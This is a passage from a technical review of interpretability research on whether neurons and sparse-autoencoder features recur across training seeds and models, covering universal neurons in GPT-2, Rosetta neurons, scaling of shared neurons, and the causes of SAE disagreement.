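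A unit that recurs may be more active in one network than in another. One second-layer unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other networks averaged about 27. Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't detect this difference. Li and colleagues also didn't estimate the best correlation that unrelated units would reach. Two units might correlate moderately just because both respond more to high-contrast images, so matches only a little above 0.5 are hard to interpret.

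### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, added such a baseline and studied the same question in language models. They compared neurons across Stanford's five GPT-2 Medium runs, labelled *a* to *e*, using the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with the attention layers. Each model has 24 MLP layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 neurons in all.

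They correlated every neuron in model *a* with every neuron in each of the other four, at any depth, over 100 million tokens from the Pile. They estimated that storing the activations of just two models would take 36 petabytes, so they kept running sums and calculated the correlations from those at the end.

For the baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random weighted combinations of those neurons. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation of neuron *i* with neuron *j* of model *m*, and *r̄*ᵢⱼ its correlation with random combination *j*, the excess correlation of neuron *i* is

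$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}}\Big(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar r_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

A neuron that correlates equally well with single neurons and with random combinations of neurons scores zero, because the match would show only that the two layers share a space. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they say that no threshold is principled. The rule is fairly strict, since a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and an average baseline of 0.35 would fail. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia with 160 million parameters.

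| Model | MLP neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

(The paper prints 1.23 per cent for GPT-2 Medium, but its own count gives 1.27.)

The score is an average over four models, so a neuron could pass despite a weak match in one of them, which a strict intersection would not allow. This seems uncommon. For universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. The best-matching neurons also tended to be at a similar depth to the original.

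#### What the universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons had larger weights than other neurons in the same layer and were active less often. Their values before the activation function were usually negative but occasionally very high. This is the pattern expected of a neuron that detects one rare thing. The values of most other neurons were roughly normally distributed.

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test divides the tokens into two groups, such as those that contain a digit and those that do not, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the division explains:

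$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here *v* is the neuron's activation, *y* is 1 for tokens that pass the test and 0 for the rest, and β is the share that pass. A score of 1 means that the test accounts for the neuron completely. The tests and inspections produced a partial list of families:

| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word; the most common family, mostly in the first two layers |
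| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it; a kind of unigram neuron, found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma; most often in layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's position in the text, whatever the token is; mostly in layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar properties; at all depths |
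| Semantic | A topic or setting, such as places in Japan, medical text or text not in English |

A single model often had several universal neurons of the same narrow type. GPT-2 Medium, for example, had 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. Universal neurons therefore outnumber the distinct features they detect. Judging by their weights, few of these neurons were exact copies of one another. They may respond alike to common inputs but differ on rare ones, or the model may average several noisy detectors of the same feature.

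#### What the neurons do

A neuron's output weights also determine its direct effect on the score of each possible next token. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers had one of three kinds of effect. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary, such as tokens that begin with a space, and lower the rest. In all five GPT-2 Medium runs, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end.

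Gurnee and colleagues tested two other roles by changing neurons' activations. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. The model rescales its residual stream to a standard size before computing the scores, so adding a large vector with little direct effect on them shrinks the contribution of everything else. The scores then move closer together, and the prediction becomes less certain. When the researchers fixed this neuron at higher values, the entropy of the prediction rose sharply, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer, with output weights in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886), had the reverse effect. But raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, so its role in normal use may be more complicated.

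The second role appears to be helping to switch attention heads off. A head often puts all its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. In the median head, the vector drawn from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the marker is almost switched off. Gurnee and colleagues removed the contribution of one layer-4 neuron from the input of a layer-5 head. The head then attended less to the marker and its output grew, as would be expected if the neuron normally helps to switch the head off.

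They found the neurons for these two interventions by examining weights, not by matching activations across seeds. They ran the attention test in one GPT-2 Medium model and the entropy test in one model of each size. These experiments are good evidence that some neurons play these roles, but weaker evidence that corresponding neurons play them in every training run.

### When universal neurons form, and what removing them does

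Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 Small runs through training, measuring excess correlation over 5 million tokens at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of 400,000.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.6 | At 0.5 | At 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

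At every threshold, the first checkpoint studied already had more than four fifths as many universal neurons as the last, so most of the growth happened in the first quarter of training, which the study did not cover. Earlier checkpoints from the same runs could show more precisely when it happened. The threshold affects the share of neurons counted as universal much more than the checkpoint does. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by nearly five.

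The 5.71 per cent that Nandan and colleagues found is not directly comparable with the 4.16 per cent that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Nandan and colleagues calculated a percentage for each pair of models and then averaged the percentages, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over four models before applying the threshold.

Over 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. The rate was above 90 per cent in layers 10 and 11, and lower in the middle layers.

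To test whether these neurons matter, Nandan and colleagues set their outputs to zero. This raised the model's loss and changed its predicted probabilities much more than removing non-universal neurons did. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. According to the paper, removing *all* the non-universal neurons changed the output minimally. If so, GPT-2 Small makes almost no use of about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. Elsewhere the paper calls them control neurons without giving their number, so the control group may have been smaller. If the two groups were the same size, the result would support the more modest and plausible conclusion that a universal neuron matters more than a typical one, as its larger weights also suggest.

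### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for units that recur in vision models with different architectures and training tasks, not just different seeds. The models included classifiers, models trained without labels, a model trained on images with captions, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into images.

The search uses one GAN, *G*, as the anchor. It produces a set of images, 1,600 in the paper's experiments, and the other models *D*₁ to *D*ₘ process those same images. Each unit has an activation map that shows where in the image it is active. The method resizes the maps to a common resolution and correlates them over all images and positions. It then keeps a pair of units if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. If BB(*G*, *D*ᵢ) is the set of pairs kept for model *D*ᵢ, the Rosetta neurons are

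$$R=\{(j,k_1,\dots,k_m)\;:\;(j,k_i)\in \mathrm{BB}(G,D_i)\ \text{for every } i\}$$

Each member of *R* contains one GAN unit *j* and a partner for it in every other model, so *R* is a strict intersection anchored on the GAN. A last step merges members whose GAN units are mutual neighbours within the GAN. This typically left about 50 concepts, including object parts, colours, outlines and shading.

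Units that visibly match don't always detect what they appear to. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, matched units in the GAN and a second model were active where the tongue would normally be. Both may have learned the usual surroundings of a tongue. According to the paper, correlation can produce spurious matches like this.

The paper also used the neurons to edit images. It searched for a new noise input that would give the chosen GAN units the desired activations, because changing units directly produced artefacts in large GANs. Lowering the activations of one or two units could empty a glass of beer or remove the food from a plate. These edits connect the units to visible content, though changing the noise can also alter many other units.

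### Larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a similar method to study how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They compared language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Each time, they ran two models of similar size from different families on about 10 million tokens of the Pile and kept pairs of neurons that were each other's nearest neighbour. Because the families divide text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models share.

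The number of shared neurons |*R*| closely followed a power law in the average number of neurons *x*:

$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

With α at 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion that are shared falls by 60 per cent. Vision models of up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

Mutual nearest neighbours need a control because the rule sets no minimum correlation. In an *N* × *N* table of independent random similarities, each entry has a 1/(2*N* − 1) chance of being the highest in both its row and its column, so unrelated networks could have about *N*/2 mutual pairs. Similarities between real neurons are far from independent, and the measured chance level was much lower. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions in one model's activations, only about 20 to 100 pairs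 remained, and the number did not grow steadily. Untrained networks also gave few matches.

#### Why the shared fraction might shrink

They explain the power law with a model in which features compete for clean representation. Let feature *r* have importance *w*ᵣ proportional to *r*^(−β), with β > 1, and let *s*ᵣ measure how far the best neuron for that feature is free of other features. A network with *N* neurons divides a limited budget of this isolation among its features so as to solve

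$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings diminishing returns. At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ) is constant. If *r*₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, then

$$s_r=\Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta}-1\qquad\text{for } r\le r_0$$

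For large networks, the sum of these terms grows in proportion to *r*₀^β. This sum must equal the budget κ*N*, so *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/β). The number of features isolated well enough to match across models grows at the same rate, which is slower than *N*. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. In this model, limited capacity could produce the curve, but the model assumes that importance follows a power law and that features always outnumber neurons.

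It also predicts that the shared neurons should become purer as models grow, while the rest remain mixed. Dravid and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia, where the output weights of shared neurons became more concentrated on a few tokens as model size increased, but those of other neurons did not. In the vision model OpenCLIP, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron had a single coherent meaning, based on the images that activated it most strongly. The fraction that did rose with model size for shared neurons and fell for the others.

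The shared neurons also became more specialised, with a growing proportion of their strongest activations on code and mathematics. The researchers used one in Pythia-6.9B that was active on JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. It achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. This comparison includes only one neuron of each kind.

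The power law does not describe the effect of changing the seed, because the models in each comparison differ in architecture and usually in training data. The seed results from Gurnee and colleagues do not fit it well. The larger GPT-2 Medium had fewer universal neurons than GPT-2 Small, and Pythia-160M had less than a third as many as GPT-2 Small despite having the same number of neurons. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the matching rules differ, so it is still unclear how overlap between seeds changes with model size.

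### Why few neurons match

An overlap of 1 to 5 per cent does not mean that two runs share only 1 to 5 per cent of their features. Suppose run A has a separate neuron for each of many independent features of equal variance, while each neuron in run B adds together *m* of the same features. The correlation between an A neuron and a B neuron that includes its feature is then

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

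The correlation is 0.71 when a neuron in B combines two features, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. With four or more features per neuron, no neuron in A would exceed a threshold of 0.5, even before subtracting a baseline. A linear map could still recover all of A's features exactly if B has enough different combinations. If both runs mix features, the correlations can be even lower. Two neurons that each add ten features, with three in common, have a correlation of 0.3.

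Mixing also helps explain why universal neurons are often easy to interpret. A neuron that responds to one common feature can match a similar neuron in another network, while one that mixes ten features would need a match with nearly the same mixture. Matching therefore favors neurons with a single clear meaning, so the matched neurons are a biased sample of what the networks share.

Some direct evidence points to shared features behind unmatched neurons. In the first two layers of Li and colleagues' networks, small groups of units predicted many units that had no single counterpart. The evidence for deeper layers is less favourable, since Li and colleagues' linear maps failed there, and Wang and colleagues found almost no small groups of neurons that spanned the same space in two networks. Low overlap between neurons could mean that features recur in different mixtures or that they do not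 recur at all. Telling these apart requires first separating the features from the neurons, which researchers train sparse autoencoders to do.

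## How far sparse autoencoders agree across seeds on one model

Before using SAEs to compare two networks, a researcher needs to know how well two SAEs trained on the same network agree. The experiments below keep the network fixed and change only the SAE, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs.

### Matching encoders and decoders

Paulo and Belrose trained their first two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of the Pile. They then ran one-to-one assignment twice, once on the cosines between encoder directions and once on those between decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both assignments pair it with the same feature and both cosines are at least 0.7.

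By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. The cosine similarities had two peaks, one for close matches and one for what Paulo and Belrose call orphans, features whose assigned partners were nearly unrelated to them. The average similarity was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder assignments agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed, so the double rule seems to reject mostly poor matches. Matching each feature to its most similar counterpart, instead of assigning partners one to one, hardly changed the share.

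The often-quoted figure of 30 per cent shared features, or about 39,000, comes from SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study. Both the model and the dictionary were larger than in the first experiment, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which of them lowered the share. But on Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose varied the settings one at a time. Agreement fell when the dictionary had more features or when more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Agreement was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last layer.

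They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer and compared all nine. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each SAE, this figure would be about 1 per cent, so mostly the same features must fail to match each time. Gerasimov and colleagues later measured this pattern with 96 dictionaries.

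Some orphans are evidently clear features that one SAE found and another missed. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description identified the text that activates it. Features shared by more SAEs had better scores on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on short strings inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

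### A mean similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that researchers should routinely report agreement across seeds, and that well-chosen SAEs can agree closely. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of *M* features with decoder directions **d**ᵢ and **e**ⱼ, it is

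$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_{\pi(i)}|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The score is 1 if the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, scale and sign of their directions. Unrelated dictionaries still score above 0.

Song and colleagues first tested the score on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. They compared TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest strengths, with standard SAEs, which put an L1 penalty on the strengths. The TopK SAEs recovered the true features with a mean cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAEs. PW-MCC, which doesn't require knowing the true features, settled at similar values. This was an easy case, since the dictionary had as many elements as there were true features and *k* was also correct.

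On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 across three seeds. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so SAEs tuned for something else, such as reconstruction, might agree less across seeds.

### Why a mean and a share can disagree

A mean similarity of 0.80 sounds much better than a shared fraction of 42 per cent, but one pair of dictionaries could produce roughly both numbers. Suppose each dictionary has ten features:

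| | Cosines of the ten matched pairs | Mean | Share at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of SAEs | Four at 0.98, six at 0.68 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Second pair of SAEs | Eight at 0.75, two at 0.10 | 0.62 | 80% |

The first pair has a higher mean but a lower share than the second. Six of its features narrowly fail to count as matches, so they raise the mean without adding to the share. Requiring the encoders to match too could lower the share further but would not change the mean, which depends only on the decoders.

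The two measures also moved in opposite directions in one of Jedryszek and Crook's experiments on handwritten digits. When they added a penalty on the SAE's weights, the mean best-match cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.39. The share of features that met their strict rule, which closely follows Paulo and Belrose's, rose from 1.7 to 12.5 per cent.

A mean is also hard to translate into a number of recurring features. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean matched cosine of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv2, and interprets this, as a first approximation, as half the concepts recurring and half being new. But the mean would also be 0.5 if every feature had a cosine of 0.5 with its partner, in which case none would pass a threshold of 0.7.

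Song and colleagues also grouped the matched pairs from two of their TopK SAEs by similarity. Of 16,383 pairs, 13,640 had a cosine above about 0.58, so at most 83 per cent could have reached 0.7. If the mean for these two SAEs was 0.80, the counts imply that at least 48 per cent reached 0.7. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because these limits apply only to decoders, and Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had twice as many features and were trained on activations from a different part of the model.

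Most pairs with low cosines seem to be different features. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10, using 20 pairs from each cosine range. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 and at most 4.1 in every lower range. Agreement also depended on how often a feature was active, with a mean cosine of 0.51 for the 127 rarest features and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent.

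### TopK or an L1 penalty

The results of the two papers also differ on which type of SAE is more reproducible. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M. The papers' different measures probably don't fully explain this.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence in favour of the L1 penalty. L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small in the usual way, to reconstruct activations, learned similar features with two different seeds. Those trained only to preserve the model's final output learned quite different features with each seed. When training also required the activations in later layers to stay close to their original values, the SAEs again learned similar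 features. Apparently many sets of features can produce the same output, and reconstructing activations narrows the choice.

Dead features, which are never active, may explain part of the conflict. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose suggested this in the public discussion of their paper. A dead feature receives little or no training and may stay close to its random starting direction, so it is unlikely to have a match. In Song and colleagues' experiment, many rarely active features lowered the standard SAEs' average agreement. Song and colleagues also tuned each type of SAE separately for agreement, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared types at similar sparsity. The evidence doesn't yet support a general ranking of the two types.

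### Smaller dictionaries

The simplest way to raise agreement is to learn fewer features. In an extreme case, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of only 15 features in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted a short list of the kinds of steps a language model takes when reasoning through a problem, so they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a TopK SAE on the averages.

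The SAE was retrained with five seeds on layer 16 of ORZ-7B, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. In an average comparison, one-to-one matching gave 14 of the 15 features (93.3 per cent) a partner with a cosine above 0.7. The mean cosine was 0.886. Fifteen features may be enough to separate broad kinds of reasoning step, but they can't replace the thousands that a larger SAE finds in individual tokens. The small dictionary is not necessarily the only cause of the high agreement, because averaging over sentences may also have helped.

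### Weight regularisation

Jedryszek and Crook tried to raise agreement in large dictionaries by adding a penalty on the weights themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2+\|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\right)$$

The matrices *W*_enc and *W*_dec hold the encoder and decoder weights. In the language-model experiments, every decoder direction had a fixed length of 1, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder.

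The experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds. Fewer than 2 per cent of features met the strict rule without the penalty, compared with about 35 per cent of the surviving features with it. But few features survived. In the setting that allowed 40 active features per token, the penalty reduced the weights of all but 1,699 features to zero.

With the weight penalty, the share of features that agreed across seeds rose from 2 to 35 per cent, but their number rose only from about 330 (of 16,384) to about 600 (of 1,699). The starting share was also unusually low, since Paulo and Belrose found 42 per cent on a larger Pythia model with twice as many features and no weight penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by reducing the dictionary to a suitable size, but they did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with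 about 1,700 features.

The penalty may also make features more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the text the model writes. Among features with a valid automatic description, the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. However, Jedryszek and Crook excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled from the regularised SAE because they had no valid description. Counting these as failures would reduce the rate to 8.0 per cent. That assumption is pessimistic, but it shows that much of the apparent gain depends on which features the test included.

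### Archetypal dictionaries

Fel and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the archetypal SAE, which ties every feature to the data. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors or, in the practical version, of a fixed set of cluster centres. If the rows of *C* are the centres and *D* is the dictionary, then

$$D=WC,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=1$$

Archetypal SAEs keep the dictionary inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from that region. Fel and colleagues reported that archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods, and that the relaxed version matched ordinary SAEs at reconstructing activations.

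Brzozowski and Chung found that the archetypal runs in this comparison all started with exactly the same decoder, because they used the same cluster centres and *W* began as the identity matrix. Ordinary SAEs started with different random decoders. The archetypal runs' agreement at the end of training could therefore be left over from their shared start. Brzozowski and Chung call this kind of agreement stability, and distinguish it from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points move towards the same solution.

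One test of stabilisation used archetypal SAEs with different random starting decoders. The SAEs had 4,096 features and were trained on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distance between runs was defined as 1 minus the mean best-match cosine. Over 50 million tokens, this distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 for archetypal SAEs, while ordinary TopK SAEs finished only 0.17 apart. The archetypal constraint made the runs converge more slowly.

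A second experiment gave ordinary SAEs the advantage of a shared start. This time the distance is 1 minus the mean cosine after one-to-one assignment, and *R*² is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs:

| | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 *R*² | Pythia-160M distance | Pythia-160M *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
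| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When given the same start, ordinary SAEs agreed more closely than archetypal ones and reconstructed the activations better. The shared start is therefore enough to explain the archetypal SAEs' advantage in these tests. The distance of 0.200 in the first row is equivalent to a mean cosine of 0.80, which matches Song and colleagues' earlier score on Pythia-160M.

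Brzozowski and Chung's other criticism is that uncentred activations can inflate the cosine. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the vectors that represent them will have high cosines with one another even when they differ in every other respect. The points (3, 1) and (3, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0.8, but after subtracting their mean, (3, 0), they point in opposite directions. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for DINOv2, and it fell to about zero after centring. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung didn't find it in the public code. They centred the activations in both their experiments, so their conclusion about the shared start doesn't depend on this criticism.

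The tests covered photographs of one kind of animal and one layer of one language model, without a search for better settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere. A shared start also lets different researchers obtain nearly the same dictionary and refer to the same features, but this agreement is not evidence that the data determine those features. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar doubt about a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, after learning that every SAE in the collection it used had started from the same seed.

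### Unusually large activations

Agreement on a dictionary's most important features may matter more than agreement across the whole dictionary, because researchers often select those features for closer study. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured a feature's importance by how much setting its strength to zero raised the model's prediction error. In five language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, 47 to 63 per cent of all features had a match in another run, but only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important did.

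The paper attributes this to massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates on a few tokens. They can place nearly all of a layer's variance along one direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, this component accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct such a direction in many ways. Suppose the large signal is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can represent it with a strength of 10. Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also represent it, with strengths of about 8.3 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Training with different seeds can produce different combinations. Removing the first of the two features leaves about (5, −6.7), which has a large error in the second coordinate, where the original signal was zero. Each feature therefore looks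 very important even though neither is likely to recur across seeds.

The dictionaries fit this account. Each had 38 to 106 features partly aligned with the first component, and at most 2.6 per cent of these had a match in another run. Five of the ten dictionaries also had one or two features much more closely aligned with the component, and these recurred in every run.

An L1 penalty should favour the single feature, since its strength is 10 and the strengths of the other two add up to about 16.7. Adding a small penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the match rate of the top 50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1 per cent. SAEs with a standard L1 penalty had match rates of 95 to 100 per cent in all eight models tested. These results support Paulo and Belrose's ranking of the two types of SAE, but only for the most important features.

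In the same paper, removing the first component before training and adding it back to the SAE's output raised the match rate of the top 50 features in the affected models from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. It also improved reconstruction of the remaining activity. For an existing SAE, leaving the partly aligned features out of the importance ranking worked about as well and required no retraining.

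Even after the correction, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features had a match. Massive activations therefore explain why the top-ranked features fail to recur, but most of the disagreement across the dictionary must have other causes. The effect was absent in two Gemma models, where the first component was less dominant, and in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B.

This result can be reconciled with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features contribute the most in GPT-2. They removed random groups of features, while the reversal here appears only at the very top of the ranking. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model.

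### The main measurements

These studies differ in both matching criteria and training, so dictionary size alone can't explain why their results differ. For example, under the same matching rule, Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries agreed more than the much smaller ones in the study of massive activations. This may be because Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, while the other study repeatedly sampled 5 million. None of the criteria tests whether matched features have the same effect on the model, and Li found in removal experiments that many do not.

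| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, no weight penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both absolute cosines above 0.7 | Under 2% |
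| Jedryszek and Crook, weight penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384, of which about 1,700 survived | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both absolute cosines above 0.7 | About 35% of survivors |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Best decoder match at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Five models, including GPT-2 | 3,072 to 16,384 | Best decoder match at least 0.7 | 47–63% of all features, 5–11% of the top 50 |
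| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B | 15 | One-to-one match above 0.7 | 93.3% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean absolute decoder cosine, one-to-one | 0.80 |
| Brzozowski and Chung, ordinary SAE | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Mean best-match decoder cosine | 0.83 |
| Brzozowski and Chung, archetypal SAE with random starts | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Mean best-match decoder cosine | 0.65 |

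## Why sparse autoencoders disagree across seeds

Two SAEs can reconstruct one model's activations about equally well and still learn different features. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The network has no single correct set of features | Dictionaries disagree however large they are and however long they train |
| A correct set exists, but the dictionary is too small to hold it | Dictionaries agree on the most common features, and features in small dictionaries reappear in larger ones |
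| Training stops in different local optima, solutions that no small change improves | Some dictionaries lack clear features that others have, and a better training method raises agreement |
| Some concepts occupy several dimensions, and many sets of directions describe them equally well | Features with no individual match still span the same subspace in every run |

More than one of these explanations may be right, because different features may fail to recur for different reasons. A low match rate alone isn't enough to tell which apply. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 across dictionary seeds and interprets it as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions. The other three explanations would also fit that number. Chance might too if the layer is narrow, since the formula for random directions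 gives a best match of about 0.4 for 256 directions in 64 dimensions.

### Identifiability

A decomposition is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as the order and scale of the directions. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee identifiability. For example, a layer might have two neurons and a dictionary two directions, with negative strengths allowed for now. The original axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstruct every activation exactly. The same axes turned by 45 degrees, **u** = (0.71, 0.71) and **v** = (0.71, −0.71), do too, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either pair.

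Sparsity can break the tie if the data are themselves sparse. Suppose every activation lies on one of the original axes:

| Activation | Original axes | Turned axes | Best reconstruction from one turned axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 × (1, 0) | 2.12**u** + 2.12**v** | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (0, 2) | 2 × (0, 1) | 1.41**u** − 1.41**v** | (1, 1) |

If only one direction can be active at a time, the original axes still reconstruct both points exactly, while the turned axes lose half of the squared length. An L1 penalty is also lower for the original axes, because the strengths for the first point total 3 instead of 4.24. But the two sets of axes tie again for a TopK SAE that can use both directions at once, and for either type of SAE if the activations point in every direction equally often.

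Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 fit this example. When they raised the number of active features per token from 32 to 80, the share of unstable features (those that recur in at most 5 per cent of other runs) rose from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty, with about 62 active features per token, had only 0.3 per cent unstable features, compared with 9.8 per cent for a TopK SAE with 64. But the L1 SAE also explained less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892). The comparison suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the training objective and not from the network.

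In a dictionary with more directions than neurons, even one fixed dictionary may offer several ways to write the same activation. The spark of a dictionary *D* is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels to zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for a unique code with at most *m* active directions:

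$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2m$$

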